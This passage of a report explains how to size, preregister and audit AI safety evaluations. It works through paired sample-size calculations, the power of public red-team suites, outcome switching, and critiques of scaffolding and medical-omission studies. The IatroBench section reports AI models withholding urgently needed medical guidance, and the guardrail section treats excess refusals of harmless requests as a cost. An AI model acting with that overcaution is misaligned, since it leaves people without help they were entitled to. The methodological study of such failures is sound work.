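Each prompt scores −1 if only the current model fails it, +1 if only the retrained model fails it, and 0 if the models agree, because those prompts do not affect the difference between their failure rates. The average score is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, the expected fall of four points. The average squared score is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the variance is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584.

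To meet the condition, the upper end of the interval has to be below −1 point. That end is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, and the estimate itself will be more than 1.28 standard errors above its true value 10% of the time. For 90% power, the three points between −4 and −1 must therefore cover 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of prompts, which gives:

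*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × variance / distance² = 10.51 × 0.0584 / 0.03² ≈ 682

If the developer had used different prompts for each model, the variances of the two rates would add up to 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.112, and the same formula would require about 1,308 prompts per model. Pairing saves almost half because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and comparing their answers to the same prompt removes that shared difficulty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined 40 comparisons and found that pairing reduced the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39).

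The required number of prompts also depends heavily on the threshold. If any fall were enough, the distance would be four points instead of three, and the developer would need 384 independent prompts. If the fall had to exceed two points, the developer would need 1,534.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of the formula for benchmarks. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. However, he mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where his assumptions give 1/12, so the correct figure is 727. No single number suits every benchmark, because the variance depends on how often the two models disagree.

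*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) made the same point about language benchmarks in general: the power of a paired comparison depends on the size of the test set, the expected difference and the share of items on which the models agree. Planners sometimes leave out the share of agreement. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a test of a safety layer for chatbots that set a minimum of 197 conversations per model in advance, intended to give 80% power to detect a Cohen's *h* of 0.20. Cohen's *h* is a standardised difference between two proportions, and 0.20 is about ten percentage points when both are near 50%. But *h* doesn't reflect how often the two versions disagree about the same conversation. A minimum of 197 is about right if the correlation between their results is 0.5, but the study needs about 314 if the correlation is 0.2.

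### How often the models will disagree

The developer's least certain assumption is that the retrained model will fail only 1% of the prompts that the current model handles safely. Even two runs of the same model can disagree that often. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven models on the same 472 jailbroken prompts in a different order. With random sampling turned off, 8 to 36 answers per model still changed from harmful to harmless or back. Two models had harm rates close to the invented 8%, and their answers changed on 1.7% and 3.4% of the prompts.

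Suppose this kind of noise adds one percentage point to each type of disagreement, so that 6% of prompts fail only on the current model and 2% fail only on the retrained model. The expected fall is still four points, but the variance rises to 0.0784 and the developer needs 916 independent prompts instead of 682. With the planned 682, power drops from 90% to about 80%. The developer can estimate the noise beforehand by running the current model twice on a pilot set. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, might reduce the noise, but Miller advises against lowering it for that purpose because this changes the behaviour under test.

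### Related prompts and effective sample size

The figure of 682 assumes unrelated prompts. The developer plans to write 191 requests and reword each one four times, which is less work than inventing 682 requests. If a model has learned to refuse one wording, it will probably refuse the others, so each rewording adds less information than a new request would. For families of *m* prompts, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

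design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the correlation within a family, which in a paired study is calculated from the −1, 0 and +1 scores, not from one model's failures. With families of five and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the developer needs 682 × 1.4, or about 955, prompts. These give the same precision as 682 unrelated prompts, so their effective sample size is 682. If the correlation were 0.3, the developer would need about 1,500 prompts, and the planned 955 would give only 73% power.

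When groups are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, into its 14 subjects, which average 859 questions each. For nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the median correlation within subjects was 0.001. For one pair it was 0.036, because the difference between the two models came mainly from certain subjects. That raised the number of questions needed to compare them from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

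Counting runs instead of requests can make a study look much larger than it is. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a preregistered study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, analysed 840 trials built from 20 items and correctly grouped them by item. If the correlation between trials of the same item were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 165. Zhu and Wang also treat the item as the unit in their protocol on language and reasoning cost, where 240 items produce 47,520 runs. The 240 is provisional, and they will set the final number before the main run.

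Several answers to one prompt also form a family. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's Claude 2 report, which gave four failures among 328 prompts, although the company sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a failure, but not the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience.

### The chance of each verdict

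Before running anything, the developer can calculate how likely each verdict is. The table assumes that the models disagree on 6% of prompts in total, whatever the true change.

| True change in harmful compliance | Condition met | Inconclusive | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 4 points | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Fall of 3 points | 57% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| Fall of 2 points | 19% | 81% | 0.1% |
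| Fall of 1 point | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| No change | 0.1% | 81% | 19% |
| Rise of 2 points | under 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

The protocol is good at avoiding a bad replacement but will miss many modest improvements. By the developer's own standard, a fall of two points is worthwhile, but the test would confirm it only 19% of the time. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on clinical trials, argues that researchers should base the sample size on the smallest important difference, whereas this developer based it on the difference it hopes to see. Detecting a true fall of two points with 90% power would take about 8,800 prompts in families of five.

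The smaller test is still defensible for this decision because an inconclusive result leaves the current model in place. Users may miss an improvement but are no worse off than before. If the current model were dangerous enough to need urgent replacement, the developer would need the larger test or a different rule.

### Sample size for the guardrail

The guardrail uses the same formula because, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains, sample-size calculations for the two kinds of test are symmetrical. The developer assumes that retraining has not changed the overall refusal rate on harmless requests, but that each model refuses 3% of requests that the other answers. The variance is then 0.06 and the distance from zero to the margin is two percentage points, so the guardrail needs 10.51 × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,577 prompts, more than the primary endpoint needs, because the distance is shorter.

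With 1,577 prompts, the interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate. The retrained model can therefore pass only if its observed refusal rate rises by less than about 0.8 points, or roughly 12 extra refusals. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied a similar non-inferiority test to harmful compliance, using 889 new requests and an analysis they fixed before generating any answers. With a margin of three points, their method for restoring refusals passed on two models, where harmful compliance rose by 0.6 and 0.8 points. On a third model, the rise of 2.6 points was below the margin, but the method failed because the interval extended past it.

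A retrained model as good as the developer hopes has a 90% chance of passing each test. It must pass both, as with co-primary endpoints, so its overall chance is about 81% if the two results are independent. The developer could raise that to 90% by planning for 95% power on each test, which would require 1,181 harmful prompts and 1,950 harmless ones, about 24% more prompts in total.

The assumption that refusals won't change is probably optimistic, since training a model to refuse harmful requests can easily make it refuse some harmless ones too. If the true rise were half a point, well inside the margin, the chance of passing the guardrail would fall from 90% to 68%, and the chance of passing both tests would fall to about 61%.

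Pairs can also be incomplete, if one model's answer is missing. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, studied this problem for a stroke trial in which each patient had one ward round by video and another in person. Their method uses the incomplete pairs that the usual methods for paired data discard, which allows a smaller sample. But it assumes that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what the answer would have been. That may be false for a language model, because a long harmful answer may be more likely to time out than a short refusal. The invented protocol therefore repeats the run and counts any answer that is still missing against the retrained model.

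### Four possible results

The table shows four results the developer might get from the 955 harmful prompts, with the sentence it would report for each. Each count is the number of prompts that only one model failed.

| Only current model failed | Only retrained model failed | Change in points (95% interval) | Verdict | Reported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | −4.1 (−6.0 to −2.2) | Met | "Harmful compliance fell by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 6.0), which meets our requirement of a fall of more than one point. We will adopt the retrained model if it also passes the refusal guardrail." |
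| 35 | 15 | −2.1 (−3.8 to −0.4) | Inconclusive | "Harmful compliance fell by 2.1 points (0.4 to 3.8). The retrained model is probably better, but we cannot tell whether it is better by more than one point, so we are keeping the current model." |
| 22 | 20 | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | Inconclusive | "We measured a fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 1.4. This neither confirms nor rules out the improvement we required, so we are keeping the current model." |
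| 12 | 24 | +1.3 (−0.2 to +2.7) | Not met | "Harmful compliance rose by 1.3 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 2.7. This rules out the improvement we required but does not establish that the retrained model is worse. We are keeping the current model." |

For the first result, the change is (11 − 50)/955 = −4.1 points. The variance is 61/955 − 0.0408² = 0.0622, and the standard error, allowing for the families, is √(1.4 × 0.0622/955), or 0.95 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The 1.4 is the planned design effect, but the real analysis should estimate the clustering from the results using Miller's formula. In that formula, the overall average is subtracted from each prompt's score, and the differences are added up within each family. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared family totals, divided by the number of prompts.

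The second result is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.016 after allowing for the families. A developer who looked only at the p-value would adopt the retrained model, although the true fall could be as small as 0.4 points. The third and fourth results would both count as "no significant difference" in an ordinary test. The decision rule treats them differently because only the fourth excludes a fall of more than one point.

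McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, checks only whether the difference is zero, so it can't apply this rule. It would suit a developer who wanted to detect any improvement at all, but the choice of version would matter. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions have considerably less power than the standard one.

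Ignoring the families could change the verdict. If the current model alone failed 38 prompts and the retrained model alone failed 13, the failure rate would fall by 2.6 points. Treating the prompts as unrelated gives an interval from −4.1 to −1.2, which meets the condition. Applying the design effect of 1.4 widens the interval to between −4.3 and −0.9, which is inconclusive.

The report should also state how many prompts both models failed, because these prompts add to the retrained model's failure rate without affecting the difference between the models. A fall from 48% to 44% could pass the rule as a fall from 8% to 4% does, but few people would want to release a model that complied with 44% of harmful requests.

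### The power of eight public test suites

Many public benchmarks are too small for a comparison of this kind when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculated how often eight public suites would detect a new model that halves a harm rate of 1%. Power ranged from about 15% to 59%, as these four examples show:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
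|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or about 4,700 with a two-sided one. These power calculations depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they don't measure the suites' quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

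The audit also assumes that each model answers a separate set of prompts. Developers usually give both models the same prompts, which makes the comparison more powerful than the audit assumes. If the old model alone failed on 0.6% of the shared prompts and the new model alone failed on 0.1%, a one-sided test would need about 1,725 prompts. But the audit's calculation also treats the prompts as unrelated. If they came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 1.9 and the test would need about 3,280 prompts.

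Existing suites have more power when harms are more common. At the invented protocol's harm rate of 8%, half of the eight suites have enough power to detect a halving. A set the size of AdvBench, with 520 unrelated prompts, would have about 81% power under the protocol's stricter rule, or about 67% if the prompts came in families like the developer's.

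## Registering the plan and recording departures from it

The invented protocol fixes the endpoint, the threshold and the action that follows each result, but an outsider who reads the final report can't tell whether the developer wrote the protocol before or after seeing the results. Preregistration provides evidence of the timing. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated copy of their hypotheses, endpoints and analysis plan, usually in a registry that someone else runs, such as ClinicalTrials.gov for medical trials or the Open Science Framework (OSF) for other fields. Readers can then compare the report with the plan.

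### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on AI behaviour need registration more than most research does. Studies of people leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt takes money and weeks of work. Standard benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In an experiment on how an AI agent behaves, the researcher can change the model, the wording, the settings or the rule for interpreting answers, then run it again in seconds for pennies. Many safety evaluations are of this kind, including tests for sabotage in simulated workplaces.

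Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She tested whether language models do the same in 2,430 versions of the experiment, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each version, she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the answer moves towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

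The models' results ranged from strongly negative, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report that all of them show human-like anchoring. Readers would take this for a robustness check, although a different selection would have shown no anchoring or the opposite effect.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration, not as a study of anchoring, and the range probably exaggerates a typical researcher's freedom. Only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis; the other five change the experiment itself, so some of the spread reflects real differences between models and questions. Each version also uses one model and one question, whereas most studies average over several, which would narrow the range. Still, readers seldom learn which models and prompts a researcher tried and dropped.

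### What to deposit before the main run

Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments covers the choices that are easiest to change quietly:

| Part of the plan | What to deposit |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version names, with the access date for models that a provider hosts; for open-weight models, a code that identifies the exact file, and any compression |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, token limits, time limits and number of retries |
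| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system prompts and worked examples |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse to score |
| Exclusions | How to treat refused, malformed and filtered answers |
| Primary outcome and decision rule | The outcome, the statistical test, and the significance level or effect size that decides the verdict |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting that the researchers will try, with a promise to report them all |
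| Pilot history | How many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Records | Which outputs, data and code the researchers will share, and a statement that data collection has not begun |

The five attributes of an estimand described earlier show how much detail the primary outcome needs. For a safety evaluation, the plan should also state what the developer will do after each verdict.

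Pilot history is the least familiar item to register. Vaccaro regards trying out prompts as a legitimate part of design, but the more prompts a developer tries, the weaker the evidence from a single significant result. Suppose a developer tests a useless safeguard with 15 different system prompts on the same set of harmful requests. If the 15 results were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32%. Registering the successful prompt and running it again on the same requests would add little. On fresh requests, the chance of a false improvement returns to 2.5%. The plan should therefore list the requests used in the pilot and exclude them from the main run.

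When a study can't settle everything at the start, Vaccaro suggests registering the first stage along with rules for the next. Researchers might state that if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, they will give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they will use harder questions from a reserve set. They can also register a range of prompts and models with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

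### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, and their record shows that registration alone does not keep a study to its plan. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) checked 251 reports of drug trials published up to May 2021 for outcome switching, which means reporting a different primary outcome from the planned one. Researchers had registered 239 of the trials, but only 140 before they began recruiting patients.

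For 212 trials, Kapp and colleagues could compare the primary outcome in the registry with the one in the report. The two differed in 104 trials, or 49%:

| Change between registry and report | Trials |
|---|---|
| Replaced the primary outcome | 39 |
| Kept the outcome but changed its timing or how it was measured | 21 |
| Removed one or more primary outcomes | 19 |
| Added some and removed others | 16 |
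| Added one or more | 9 |

One team registered the change in patients' condition by day 7 as an outcome but reported the change by day 15 instead. A new treatment could easily look better on one of those days than on the other.

The reports disclosed the switch in only 16 of the 104 trials, even though Kapp and colleagues counted any mention of the changed outcome as disclosure. Readers of the reports on the other 88 could not know that an outcome had changed unless they looked up the registry. COVID-19 was a new disease, and some of the changes may have reflected what doctors had learned about it, so the switches alone don't show that researchers changed outcomes to improve their results.

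Kapp and colleagues found no change in outcome switching between the preprint and journal versions of 78 trials, and only one trial had added a justification. They note that peer reviewers rarely compare a report with its registry entry. A developer that registers a safety evaluation should therefore have a named person make that comparison and publish it with the results.

### Rules for changing a registered plan

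Researchers can legitimately change a plan before they have seen any results that the change could affect. They should date the change, give the reason and report it alongside the original plan. Researchers in the novice biology trial lowered a success threshold after the laboratory work, but they met the timing condition because they did not yet know which participants had used AI. Benchmark evaluators can get the same protection by replacing the models' names with codes until the scoring is final.

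Researchers may discover a serious error only after they see the results. Vaccaro accepts departures from a plan if researchers disclose and justify them, but a correction made this late carries less weight because the researchers know which verdict it favours. They should report the result with and without the correction. The table applies these rules to the invented protocol for replacing a model.

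| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The provider withdraws the automated judge before the main run. | Register a dated amendment that names the new judge, and check it against human labels. |
| During scoring, with the models' names hidden, someone finds 30 duplicate prompts. | Remove the duplicates for both models, and report the date and number. |
| After the verdict, someone finds that the scoring code misread some refusals. | Correct the code for both models and report both verdicts. If they differ, run a new test on fresh prompts. |
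| The result is inconclusive, but the jailbreak results look good. | Report the verdict as inconclusive. To base a decision on jailbreaks, register a new test. |

### A registered study of scaffolds

David Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, has registered two large benchmark studies and published how each departed from its plan. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), he tested whether models score differently on safety benchmarks when software splits up or reviews their work. He ran six models on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, which covered bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals. Each model answered in four configurations:

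- **Direct:** the model receives the question and answers it.
- **ReAct:** the model works in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

This produced 62,808 observations, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. In the primary test, he rejected the hypothesis that all four configurations have the same rate of safe answers (p < 10⁻⁵⁵). With so many observations, the equivalence tests are more informative, and for these he had registered a margin of two percentage points.

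| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) | Equivalent within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | no |

ReAct and multi-agent were statistically significantly worse than direct use, but still equivalent to it within the margin. Without a registered margin, a critic could have emphasized that the fall was significant, while a developer could have emphasized that it was small.

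The equivalence holds only for the average over these benchmarks and models. On individual benchmarks, ReAct was equivalent to direct use on three of the four and multi-agent on only one. Opposite effects on different models could also cancel out in the average. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a developer that uses one model needs that model's result.

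### How much of the fall was a format effect

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When map-reduce splits a question into parts, the calls that answer the parts rarely receive the answer options, and only the final call receives the whole question. In three samples of these intermediate prompts, Gringras found answer options in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125. Scores fell most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are both multiple-choice, and improved on the open-ended refusal benchmark.

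In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Gringras reported that giving the answer options to every intermediate call recovered 40% to 89% of the drop in the safety score. By those figures, much of the apparent loss of safety came from intermediate calls not receiving the answer options. Most real requests have no answer options, so the 7.3-point drop is a poor estimate of how map-reduce would affect safety in real use.

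Question format also affected scores independently of the scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 matched items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was higher in open-ended form, by 19.6 percentage points for sycophancy, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 4.8 for BBQ. An automated judge scored the open-ended answers, while a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice ones, so Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement and not to differences in the models' underlying safety. A registered plan that named only "the BBQ score" would leave the choice of format open.

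### Whether model rankings reverse

Gringras wrote on his web page for *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". He based this partly on a G coefficient of 0.000. This coefficient measures how reliably a combined score would distinguish between the models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A value of 0 would mean that the benchmarks share no consistent ranking, which is a weaker claim than a complete reversal.

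Gringras has since revised the paper, and the coefficient is now 0.251 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.879), so the combined score could be almost useless or very good. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support using a single combined score to decide whether to release a model. That is fair, but six models and four benchmarks are too few to show that such scores are unreliable. The revised paper does show a clear change of ranking on the sycophancy benchmark, where GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

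### Departures and corrections in the scaffold study

The paper's log lists nine differences between the plan and the study. Gringras marks four as resolved, because the current version follows the plan on those points. The other five are:

- He replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one.
- He added a sixth AI model to the registered five, before unblinding.
- He ran 18 main alternative analyses and 384 exploratory ones, instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000.
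- He used only the short-context version of each question in the main analysis, a point that the plan had left open.
- Through a configuration error, he limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for the three scaffolds.

The token limit is the most worrying of these, because it could have cut off the scaffolds' longer answers and made the scaffolds look worse. The main finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of models, since the fall under map-reduce was still 5.6 points without Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.4 without GPT-5.2. The small falls under ReAct and multi-agent are less certain, because neither was statistically significant when Gringras left out Opus.

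Without a plan, he could have reported the opposite result. The main analysis found that the multi-agent scaffold caused a small but significant fall in safety, whereas 74.2% of the 384 exploratory analyses, which used five models, found a significant improvement. Because he registered his predictions, readers can also see which ones failed. He counts one of his four specific predictions about the benchmarks as confirmed, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. He had expected scaffolds to make no difference on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points.

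Registration did not prevent ordinary mistakes. The earlier post gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 6.0% on sycophancy. The revised paper excludes all 2,000 of that model's sycophancy records because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced the answers. The post also reported a format gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, which the revised paper corrects to 4.8. In another part of the study, a bug in the code that extracts answers created a false gap of 48 points. Gringras discovered this by reading the raw answers next to their scores. A study's log should therefore continue after publication and list corrected results as well as changes of plan.

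He also registered a follow-up study on a fresh sample of questions, but the 600 questions he used were already in the main dataset, and he did not run the registered tests. The paper says this and presents the results as descriptive, but its log of nine departures omits both changes, so a reader who checked only the log would miss them.

### IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models withhold medical information that people urgently need. In one of the 60 scenarios, a patient with ten days of a sedative left, and no doctor willing to prescribe more, asks how to reduce the dose safely. Six models gave 3,600 answers in the main run. The main measure was omission harm, scored from 0 for an answer that offers a workable way forward to 4 for one that doesn't engage at all. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, scored the answers using detailed instructions that Gringras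 wrote.

The paper sets out the registered tests beside the ones he ran. These are the most important differences:

| Registered plan | What Gringras did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model's average score per scenario, leaving out empty answers | Tested single answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones the worst score | All six models pass, instead of five |
| Check Opus's scoring against physicians, and revise its instructions if agreement is too low | Had physicians check a different judge | No adequate check of the main measure |
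| Score every answer in the main run and exclude pilot data | Used 540 scores from a pilot and 245 from the main run | More than two thirds of the scores come from the pilot |
| Test separately whether each model tells doctors more than patients | Added a test that pools five models | The pooled result is significant, but only three of the five models pass |

The first row concerns the hypothesis that omission harm is widespread. A model passed if its typical score was significantly above 0.5. GPT-5.2 often returned no text, and it passed only when those answers were counted as the worst possible omissions. Under the registered test, its p-value is 0.08, so five of the six models pass. Gringras lists the hypothesis as supported and gives the registered result in a note. A complete decision rule would have specified how many models had to pass, but the registered test, as the paper summarises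 it, gives no number, so it is unclear whether five is enough.

The missing check of Opus against physicians matters more, because every hypothesis depends on Opus's scores. Gringras had planned to revise Opus's instructions if its agreement with physicians, measured by kappa, fell below 0.60. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Instead, he and a second physician scored 100 answers to check another judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other, or better. Opus had scored only seven of those answers, with an average of 1.43, while the physicians' averages for the seven were 0.14 and 0.00.

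Seven answers are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison isn't entirely fair because the physicians used Gemini's scoring guide, which caps the score at 1 if an answer gives the patient at least one practical way forward. Opus's instructions had no such cap. Gringras argues that the guide misses serious omissions, such as telling a patient to see a doctor without giving the dosing schedule. He may be right, but the registered check would have tested Opus's scoring directly.

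The choice of judge could reverse the main finding. Across the 767 answers that both judges scored, Opus's scores averaged 1.06 and Gemini's averaged 0.15. With an average that low, at most one of the six models could have averaged above 0.5 on Gemini's scores. The evidence for widespread omission harm therefore depends on a measure that was not validated as planned.

Using pilot data weakens a registered study because the researcher may have seen the data before writing the hypotheses. Gringras had excluded such data in his plan. He also did not keep the full records for the 245 main-run scores, so other researchers can recalculate the omission results but not everything else. Readers can make these criticisms largely because he published a comparison of the study with his plan.

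### Exploration and cheap experiments

Some of the most important discoveries about AI models have been surprises, and critics worry that registration will discourage researchers from looking for them. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. Gringras's format finding, which he had not predicted, supports her view. He noticed the problem while investigating the unexpected fall under map-reduce. He then settled the design of the matched comparison before collecting its data, but the paper still labels it exploratory.

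Registration is most useful when nobody will repeat a study before someone has to act on it, as is often the case with a model release. Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because others can run it again. Vaccaro answers that the low cost also makes it easier to search for a version that works, and that rerunning the published version does not reveal the failed ones. Publishing the code has the same limitation. Horton and colleagues still have a point, because a successful repeat by another team on fresh questions is better evidence than a registration.

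There is not yet strong evidence that registration improves AI evaluations. Vaccaro cites studies in which registered psychology research reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered research. Registration would produce this pattern if it reduces selective reporting, but the pattern could also arise because careful researchers are more likely to register. The AI studies described here are too few to test the effect.

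### Models that change faster than plans

A developer may finish a new version of a model while evaluators are still writing a plan for the old one. Evaluators can shorten the work by registering a standard protocol once and adding a dated entry with each new model's version and settings. In case the tasks are too easy for a new model, the protocol can include a rule for switching to harder ones.

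A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Vaccaro recommends saving every input and output, so that others can at least see what the model did at the time. Evaluators should also check which model actually answered, as Gringras's Gemini records show.

### Secret plans and private files

Evaluators can't publish every plan. Publishing a protocol for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons might reveal which steps are hardest for an attacker, or give developers the questions in advance. One answer is the restricted registry mentioned earlier, run by government AI safety institutes. The public could learn that a plan existed, when the evaluators deposited it and whether the institute judged that they had followed it. The public would have to trust the institute, which would need enough staff to compare each plan with the evaluation that was carried out.

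A dated file on the developer's own computer is much weaker evidence than a plan deposited in an outside registry. The developer can alter the date, write several plans and show only the convenient one, or never mention a study that went badly. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, solves part of the problem. Any later edit would produce a different code, so the developer can keep the plan private and later prove that it existed when the hash was published. But a developer could publish hashes of ten plans under different names and later reveal only one. An outside registry that records every deposit under the developer's name makes this much harder to hide.

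A plan kept in a private file is better than no plan, because it can stop an honest team from changing its mind without noticing. For a small internal choice between two model versions, a private plan may be enough. When a developer wants others to rely on the result, an outside body should hold the plan.

An outside registry can't stop someone from running the whole study first, then registering the version that worked and claiming that data collection hasn't begun. Under Vaccaro's requirement to disclose pilot tests, anyone hiding an earlier run would have to make a false statement, which logs or former employees could expose. Evaluators can give stronger proof that the plan came first by having an outsider hold the test questions until it is registered.

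### Bad plans

Registration shows when researchers made a plan, not whether the plan was good. Registering Anthropic's uplift threshold of 5 would not have fixed it, because no group in the trial could have reached it. *IatroBench* has a subtler fault. For the six scenarios in which caution is the right response, Gringras registered a target for omission harm of at most 1 and a decision rule that the upper confidence limit must be at most 1.5. The average was 1.15 (interval 0.94 to 1.37), which missed the target but met the rule, and he counts the hypothesis as supported.

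Critics can find such faults if they see the plan in time. Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. A developer with less time can ask a colleague who doesn't want the model released to review the plan. The developer can also run the analysis code on invented results, including a very good one, a very bad one, one close to the threshold and one with many empty answers. If any of these produces two verdicts or none, or if one of the verdicts would require an implausible result, the developer can correct the plan before registering it.
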